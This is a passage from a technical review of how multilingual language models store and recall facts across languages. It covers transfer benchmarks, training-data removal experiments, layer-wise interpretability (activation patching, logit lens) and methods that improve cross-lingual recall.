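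The researchers found such facts in many languages, including Afrikaans and Albanian, but many of the answers could be guessed from the name, as with the facts that LAMA-UHN leaves out. Examples are the owner of Sega Sports R&D and the native language of Go Hyeon-jeong, which is Korean. After the researchers set these aside, some facts remained in languages such as Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. One hard-to-guess example they give is that *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC. They conclude that transfer happens but is limited.

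Even this remainder probably includes guesses and search errors. The filter for names that give away the answer covered only a few relations and left out birthplaces, so the remaining facts include Aleksandar Novaković's birth in Belgrade, which a model could guess from his name. They also include, in Afrikaans, London as the capital of the United Kingdom. The Afrikaans Wikipedia very likely has a passage that mentions both, so the search may have missed it. The method can also undercount transfer, because a model may have learned a fact from English even if a Galician article states it too.

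Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic*, a test for current models based on the same idea. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each question into the other 11. One of the articles, which existed only in the German Wikipedia, was about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

The transfer score is the share of questions a model gets right in a target language, out of those it gets right in the source language. The overall score also depends on how many it gets right in the source language:

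overall score = share right in the source language × transfer score

For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, this was about 64% × 65% = 41.6%. GPT-4o had a slightly higher transfer score of 67%, while Olmo 2 7B scored only 17%. These averages appear to include the source language, where success is automatic. Without it, Gemini's transfer score would be about 62%.

Transfer depended heavily on the pair of languages. Gemini scored 100% from German to Indonesian, which both use Latin script, but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Larger Qwen 2.5 models recalled more facts in the source language, but transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters.

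These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but a somewhat later one, GLM-4.5-Air, also shows large gaps between languages. When Bandarkar and colleagues tested it on 383 of the questions, it answered only 9 correctly in all 12 languages, 202 in some but not all, and 172 in none.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall and 94.3% when the prompt included the passage in its original language, so reading the question doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Naming the source language and giving the article's original title raised the score from 34.5% to 47.4%, so the model had stored some of the facts it had got wrong but needed help to retrieve them.

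A transfer score of 65% may be higher or lower than the share of facts the model actually moved between languages. The model may have learned about Tobias Meister, a German dubbing actor, from an English website, even if the English Wikipedia has no article about him. Goldman and colleagues assume that such text is rare, but they can't check the training data of Gemini or GPT-4o. The model may also guess some answers correctly and get others wrong only because it has trouble with a name.

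### Removing the facts from the training text

Researchers who train their own models can remove a fact from the training data instead of looking for facts that happen to be absent. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained an English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They made several versions of the Persian text, removing different amounts of information about the subjects of 500 facts.

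For each fact, the model had to choose the right answer from five candidates. The wrong answers were deliberately plausible. For Einstein's place of death, they might be other cities where he could have died. Random guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% in Persian before any Persian training.

| Persian training text | All facts | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
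|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences with both subject and object removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

*Percent right in Persian, with closely matched wrong answers.*

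Training on Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points, but by only 6.4 points when all sentences mentioning the subjects were removed. Removing a similar amount of text at random had almost no effect, so the smaller gain wasn't due to having less text. The model therefore learned most of what it could recall in Persian from Persian text.

The results also show that searching for absent facts is risky, because a model may learn a fact from text that seems not to contain it. Removing only the sentences that named both subject and object left accuracy at 40.0%. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighboring sentences.

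How much transfer is left can be estimated from the facts that the model got right in English. With every mention of the subjects removed, it got 39.9% of these right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of the facts it got wrong in English. If the second figure represents guessing, the share t that the model really transferred satisfies

t + (1 − t) · 0.244 = 0.399

which gives t ≈ 0.21, or about one fact in five. This is only a rough estimate, because facts that are easy in English may also be easier to guess in Persian. With randomly chosen wrong answers, the 39.9% rises to 49.9%, so an easier test would have made transfer look more common.

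Transfer was also more likely for well-known subjects. The model did little better than the untrained baseline on subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, but got 46–51% right for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, and facts about them hardly transferred.

Removing a subject also prevents the model from learning how its name is written in Persian, so some of the failures may come from not recognizing the name. To check this, the researchers kept the names but put them in sentences that gave no information about the subject. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the added sentences were repetitive and may have harmed the model.

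The experiment is much stronger evidence of where the answers come from than a correlation with Wikipedia articles, but it covers only one small model and two languages with different scripts. Gaber and colleagues inserted invented facts into English and Arabic text and found even less transfer. Neither result shows how much knowledge would transfer between English and German in a much larger model.

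### When models come to share facts

Whether a model shares facts between languages can depend on its training text. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained models of about 2 million parameters on facts about invented people in two artificial languages. Sentences such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" had different words in each language, but the names of people and cities were the same. Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which it had learned them, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

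The models that transferred facts well had similar internal states for the same fact in both languages. A measure of this similarity correlated at 0.97 with accuracy across languages. The researchers suspected that models separate the languages when a sentence's language helps predict the answer, for example if Spanish text mentioned Spanish cities more often.

Adding facts about new people improved transfer when the additions made each city and year equally common in both languages, even though no more facts appeared in both. When the same additions made the imbalance worse, transfer declined. Transfer could also differ between kinds of facts within one model. In one case, it was perfect for years but not for cities.

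Blum and colleagues conclude that facts transfer only when a model represents the two languages together. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) found that a shared representation isn't always enough. They trained models on moves from the board game Othello, written in several artificial languages. Some models represented the game in the same way across languages but still failed to transfer what they learned. Transfer improved when the researchers trained the models to answer in a common output format. A model may therefore need to share both information and its way of producing answers across languages.

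## Why can a model state a fact in one language and miss it in another?

A model that names Dante's birthplace in Italian but not in Japanese may be unable to retrieve the fact from a Japanese question. It may also retrieve the answer but fail to produce it in Japanese. Researchers can't tell which failure occurred from the model's answers alone, so they have traced recall through the layers. They started from the three-step account developed on English models, in which early layers enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and later layers extract the answer there.

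### What the end of the prompt carries

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* tested this account on three models, in English and ten other languages. XGLM and EuroLLM are generative models with 7.5 and 9 billion weights, respectively. The third, mT5, has an encoder that reads the prompt and a separate decoder that uses the encoder's output to write the answer.

Much of the account of recall in English also held for other languages. In EuroLLM and mT5, though not in XGLM, feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name were important for recall. The final step, extracting the answer, differed more. Attention did most of the extraction in English, but in most other languages the feed-forward layers of XGLM and EuroLLM did a large part of it.

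The researchers used activation patching to find out when the output language starts to affect the model's computation. They copied the state after a given layer at the end of an English prompt into the same place in a prompt in another language. For the English prompt "France's capital is", the table shows what the model should answer if the copied state contains only some of the information it needs.

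| Information in the copied state | "La capital de Alemania es" (The capital of Germany is) | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (The official language of France is) |
|---|---|---|
| None of it yet | Berlín | francés |
| Relation | Berlín | París |
| Relation and language | Berlin | Paris |
| Relation, language and answer | Paris | Paris |

*Expected answers after copying a state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt. The accents mark the Spanish names.*

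With the Spanish sentence about Germany, the models often answered "Berlin", in English. The copied state must have carried something like an instruction to name the capital in English, which the later layers applied to Germany. If the state had already contained the answer, the models would have answered "Paris". Since the instruction worked on a representation of Germany built from the word "Alemania", that representation must be at least partly common to both languages.

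The second Spanish sentence helps distinguish the effect of the relation from that of the language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, states from some middle layers led to the Spanish answer "París". These states already specified the capital relation, but not yet English as the answer language. So the relation reaches the end of the prompt first, then the language, and the answer comes last. In mT5 this mixed answer was very rare, because the relation and the language arrive at about the same layers of the decoder.

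Models may fail to recall a fact in some languages because they are worse at working out what the question asks for. In one experiment, an English prompt and a prompt in another language asked for the same relation. Replacing the model's state in the other-language run with one from the middle layers of the English run sometimes made the right answer in the other language more likely.

But the study covers only facts that the models got right. XGLM got 1,812 right in English and six in Japanese, so the researchers left Japanese out for that model. The experiments show how successful recall works, but explaining the failures requires other evidence.

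### Right answers lost in the last layers

Wang and colleagues compared the successes and failures of two models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the smallest BLOOM, on KLAR, their dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They read the models' hidden states with the logit lens, which takes a state from an earlier layer and applies the matrix that normally produces the model's final scores. This ranks tokens as if the model had to answer at that layer.

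When Llama 2 answered correctly, the right answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, the rise began at layer 15 and the English word began to fall at layer 19.

The researchers also measured how similar the states were for prompts in different languages. In the early layers, even prompts about different relations had similar states. At about layer 9, the state for "the capital of Canada" in one language began to differ from that for "the official language of Spain" in another, but it still resembled that for "the capital of Spain". In Llama 2, the states for the two capitals diverged from layer 12, and those for the same fact in two languages diverged at layer 28. The patching experiments found the same order in generative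 models, with relation first and language later, although similarity alone doesn't show what the model uses.

When the model answered incorrectly, the right answer also rose in the middle layers, but a wrong answer in the language of the question overtook it near the end. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 ranked "Ottawa" first in its intermediate layers but then answered 多伦多 (Toronto). Wang and colleagues conclude that the main cause of inconsistency between languages is the final shift into the target language.

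That conclusion depends on which failures they examined. They selected facts the model got right in English and wrong in another language, which excluded any fact the model had never learned. Their result shows where recall of these facts tends to fail, but not how common such failures are.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, examined all the failures of a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. They asked it for 477 facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in each of six languages, and it got 21.3% right. In 21.7% of the failures, the right answer appeared in English at around layer 21, but the model then failed to express it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first. So most of the errors happened before the final switch into the language of the question.

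The larger group probably includes several kinds of failure. At the last position in the prompt, the top token is often the relation, "religion", before it becomes the answer, "Buddhism". By layer 16, the relation had become the top token in 43.3% of English prompts, compared with 32.7% of prompts in other languages. This fits the patching results, which hint that the models are worse at recognizing the relation outside English. But the group would also include facts that the model doesn't know in any language, and the logit lens may miss an answer that the state holds in another form.

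### Are the middle layers working in English?

Llama 2's intermediate answers are mostly in English, even when the question and the final answer are in Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with single words in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. When the prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur", the logit lens showed "flower" in the middle layers, and the Chinese word 花 became the most likely output only near the last layer.

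In the first 40 of the largest Llama 2's 80 layers, the logit lens showed almost no preference among tokens. The entropy of its distribution was about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to 1–2 bits and the English word was the most probable. The Chinese word replaced it in the last ten layers. A preference for English isn't surprising, since English makes up 89.7% of the training data and Chinese 0.13%.

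Wendler and colleagues found that before the last ten layers, most of what the state contains has no direct bearing on the choice of the next token. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. On this view, "flower" is only the nearest word to the state, not an English answer that the model then translates.

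If the model translates, then in the Ottawa example it had the answer and mistranslated it. If the intermediate state represents a concept instead, it may have contained a less definite mixture of Canadian cities, with Ottawa as the nearest English word and Toronto as the nearest Chinese one. The model would then have encoded the fact more weakly than the intermediate ranking suggests.

The preference for English also depends on the model. BLOOM's training data is only 31.3% English, and Wang and colleagues found a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in its middle layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted for Japanese do.

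Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, raise the more basic problem that the result depends on how the researcher reads the hidden states. They applied three methods to the same states, in up to 12 models. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods: the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix, and a comparison of each state with typical states for text in each language. Both of these favored the language of the prompt in the later layers. English was also a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and Apertus, two models with better multilingual abilities than Llama 2.

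Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right. The tuned lens has its own bias because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If the model passed through English on the way to a Chinese answer, the tuned lens would tend to hide that step, so Wendler and colleagues chose not to use this method.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports newer evidence for a central role of English, based on math problems in 11 languages. Models could often give the answer before finishing their written reasoning, though this ability was weaker in languages with fewer resources. Their internal predictions still developed similarly across languages and broadly followed the English pattern. But this similarity could also come from a shared process that isn't specific to English, which would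 be enough to explain the patching results.

### Corrections that contain no facts

If the model has the facts and fails to reach them, a correction that contains no facts should recover some of the answers. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the last layers with a linear function,

h_final ≈ W · hₙ + b

where hₙ is the state after layer 30 in Llama 2 or layer 21 in BLOOM. They estimated one such function for each language, from 25 facts per relation that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on a similar number of facts reached only 72.3% and 31.7%.

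Skipping a few layers removed about 16% of Llama 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, which is good evidence that the last layers turn some right answers into wrong ones. But the function used to skip the layers could also have learned which answers are common for each relation, as tuned prompts did for BERT. The researchers did not test it on a model without stored facts.

Lu and colleagues made two corrections by adding vectors to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They had noticed that Llama-3.2-3B translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked directly, so it was often able to produce words that it failed to give as answers to questions. The first vector was

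Δ = (average state when translating a word) − (average state when recalling a fact)

Adding the first vector at layer 21 increased how often a correct intermediate answer led to a correct final answer, from 39.6% to 67.7%. The second vector was the average state from prompts that began with five solved examples. Adding it at layer 3 made the correct English answer appear more often in the middle layers. Adding both vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

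Each vector is the same for every fact and every language, so it can't contain Thailand's religion or currency. The right answers must have come from the model's weights, either as stored facts or as guesses. Some could be guesses because several of the relations, such as the colors of objects and the religions of countries, have few plausible answers, and the vectors may have steered the model toward the right kind of answer. The vectors raised accuracy by 19 points from 21.3%, which removes only about a quarter of the errors. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors.

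### Training for the same answer in every language

In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tried to improve recall through further training. Their dataset contains 58,807 Wikidata facts, each written as a question with four possible answers in 12 languages. An early version had a flaw similar to LAMA's, because always choosing the option that was most often the right answer to other questions would have scored 70%. After the researchers replaced the wrong options, this strategy scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

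They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2, whose training text is mostly English, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answers in each language.
- DCO trains it to give the possible answers similar probabilities in different languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's behavior in English as the standard for other languages.
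- Their own version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question in all 12 languages and rewards the whole set.

The reward in the last method is

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂ + b

where r is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything that isn't among the options. The bonus b is 1 if all 12 answers are right and 0 otherwise. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued the models' ordinary training on translated TED talks.

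| | OLMo 2, multiple choice | Written answers | Right in all 12 languages | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Written answers | Right in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.7 | 24.6 | 1.7 | 54.2 | 47.7 | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.8 | 61.1 | 50.5 | 8.7 |
| DCO | 47.6 | 30.9 | 6.4 | 59.4 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| CM-Align | 49.8 | 36.4 | 4.3 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 6.9 |
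| GRPO | 49.4 | 33.0 | 1.9 | 59.4 | 57.1 | 7.7 |
| Translated talks only | 46.5 | 17.1 | 2.8 | 49.0 | 38.9 | 3.9 |

*Percent. Multiple choice is PolyFact in the nine languages with the most resources, and written answers are KLAR in seven languages used in training. "Right in all 12 languages" also refers to PolyFact.*

No method was best on every measure. Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's multiple-choice score but barely improved its written answers, so the model probably learned more about the test than about retrieving facts. DCO led to the most facts being answered correctly in all 12 languages, but it did not improve Qwen's written answers. CM-Align, which relies on English, worked best for the mostly English model.

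Von Rad and colleagues removed facts from KLAR that overlapped with the training data, so the models can't have learned their newly correct written answers from the training questions. GRPO also raised OLMo 2's average from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten languages that weren't part of this training. They conclude that the inconsistency comes less from missing knowledge than from unreliable access to it.

Their error analysis suggests the access problem is more mundane. The most common failure of the original OLMo 2 was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Most of the gain from GRPO came from reducing these. In one Spanish example, the model had "London" in its later layers but failed to write "Londres", and GRPO corrected this. But among languages in Latin script, GRPO caused nearly as many new errors of this kind as it fixed. The researchers blame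 the training data, where many names have English labels even in other languages.

GRPO didn't generally reduce English's lead either. OLMo 2's written accuracy rose from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese and from 8.1% to 16.8% in Japanese, larger relative gains than in English. But English accuracy rose from 62.9% to about 74%, so its lead over Chinese grew from 53 points to about 58. If the training had mainly helped the model use shared facts in other languages, the lead should have shrunk. Much of the benefit may come from learning to give short, sensible answers in any language.

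The experiment with translated talks shows the opposite effect. OLMo 2's multiple-choice score hardly changed, while its written accuracy fell by 7.5 points. It could apparently still recognize the answers but had become worse at producing them. Qwen's scores fell on both measures. Among the other methods, supervised fine-tuning, CM-Align and GRPO lowered Qwen's score on a broader set of exam questions by 2 to 3 points in languages with fewer resources.

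Even after the most successful training, Qwen got 43% of the written answers wrong. The experiments don't show how many of these facts it lacked, because the researchers did not sort the errors by whether the model knew the fact in another language.

### Searching through other languages

Diskind and colleagues found that asking a model in several languages and taking a vote works better than asking repeatedly in one. They also tested single attempts in which the model reasoned in a different language and then answered in the language of the question. This method leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model no outside information, so new facts or patterns in training data can't confound the results.

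| One attempt | English questions | Japanese | Arabic | All 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.5 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 54.6 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 72.6 | 52.6 | 52.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning in English | 66.5 | 67.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 74.3 | 70.6 | 64.7 | 70.6 |

*Accuracy in percent on general facts from Wikidata.*

For Japanese questions, reasoning in Japanese added 13 points and reasoning in English added 28. For Chinese questions, reasoning in English scored only slightly higher than reasoning in Chinese, at 54.3% compared with 53.4%. The instructions also affect the scores, since the second and third rows both use English for the English questions but differ by 6 points. Small differences between the rows may therefore have little to do with language.

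Letting the model choose which language to reason in worked better than always using English, including on ECLeKTic, the set of facts that each appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Reasoning in English added 9 points on ECLeKTic. Having the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language added 15, bringing the score to 53.1%. Telling it the language of the original Wikipedia article gave 51.0%, so the language in which a fact is best documented isn't necessarily the best one for recalling it.

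Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, found that English can be the weaker language for facts about other cultures. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78.1% of their questions about Korea correctly in Korean and 67.6% in an English translation. For questions in Chinese, it scored 71.7% in the original and 61.2% in translation. When the researchers told the model to think in Korean and answer in English, its score on the translated Korean questions rose only to 69.3%. Machine translation may have lost some of the questions' meaning, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models retrieve every fact best through English. On Arabic questions, Gemini did better in Arabic, while Llama and Mistral did better in English.

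A successful search through English shows that the model has the fact in some form, but not that the Japanese question failed to reach a store shared across languages. Switching to English would help just as much if the model had learned the fact only from English text and kept it in a form tied to English. The logit lens results are better evidence on this point because the right answer appeared while the model was processing a question in another language, though Lu and colleagues found this in only about a fifth of the failures.

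The search results also give a rough limit on how many errors better access could fix. Diskind and colleagues counted how often at least one of 13 attempts was right. With all 13 attempts in the language of the question, the figure was 76.1%, and with one attempt in each of 13 languages it was 86.3%. Direct answers were wrong for 45.4% of the questions. If we assume that each method also finds everything the weaker one found, these errors divide as follows:

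| Direct answer was wrong, but | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| At least one of 13 attempts in the same language was right | 21.5 |
| Only attempts in other languages were right | 10.2 |
| No attempt was right | 13.7 |

*Percent, calculated from the results of Diskind and colleagues.*

Nearly half of the errors can therefore be fixed without changing the language, although some of the right answers among 13 attempts will be lucky. Changing the language fixes a further group, which is larger for Japanese, where the two figures are 68.5% and 86.2%. The remaining errors could include facts that are very hard to retrieve, but we would also expect them to include facts the model never learned. The share of unlearned facts is likely to be larger in smaller models, such as the one in the English-Persian study, which seldom recalled a fact in Persian unless it had read about it in Persian.
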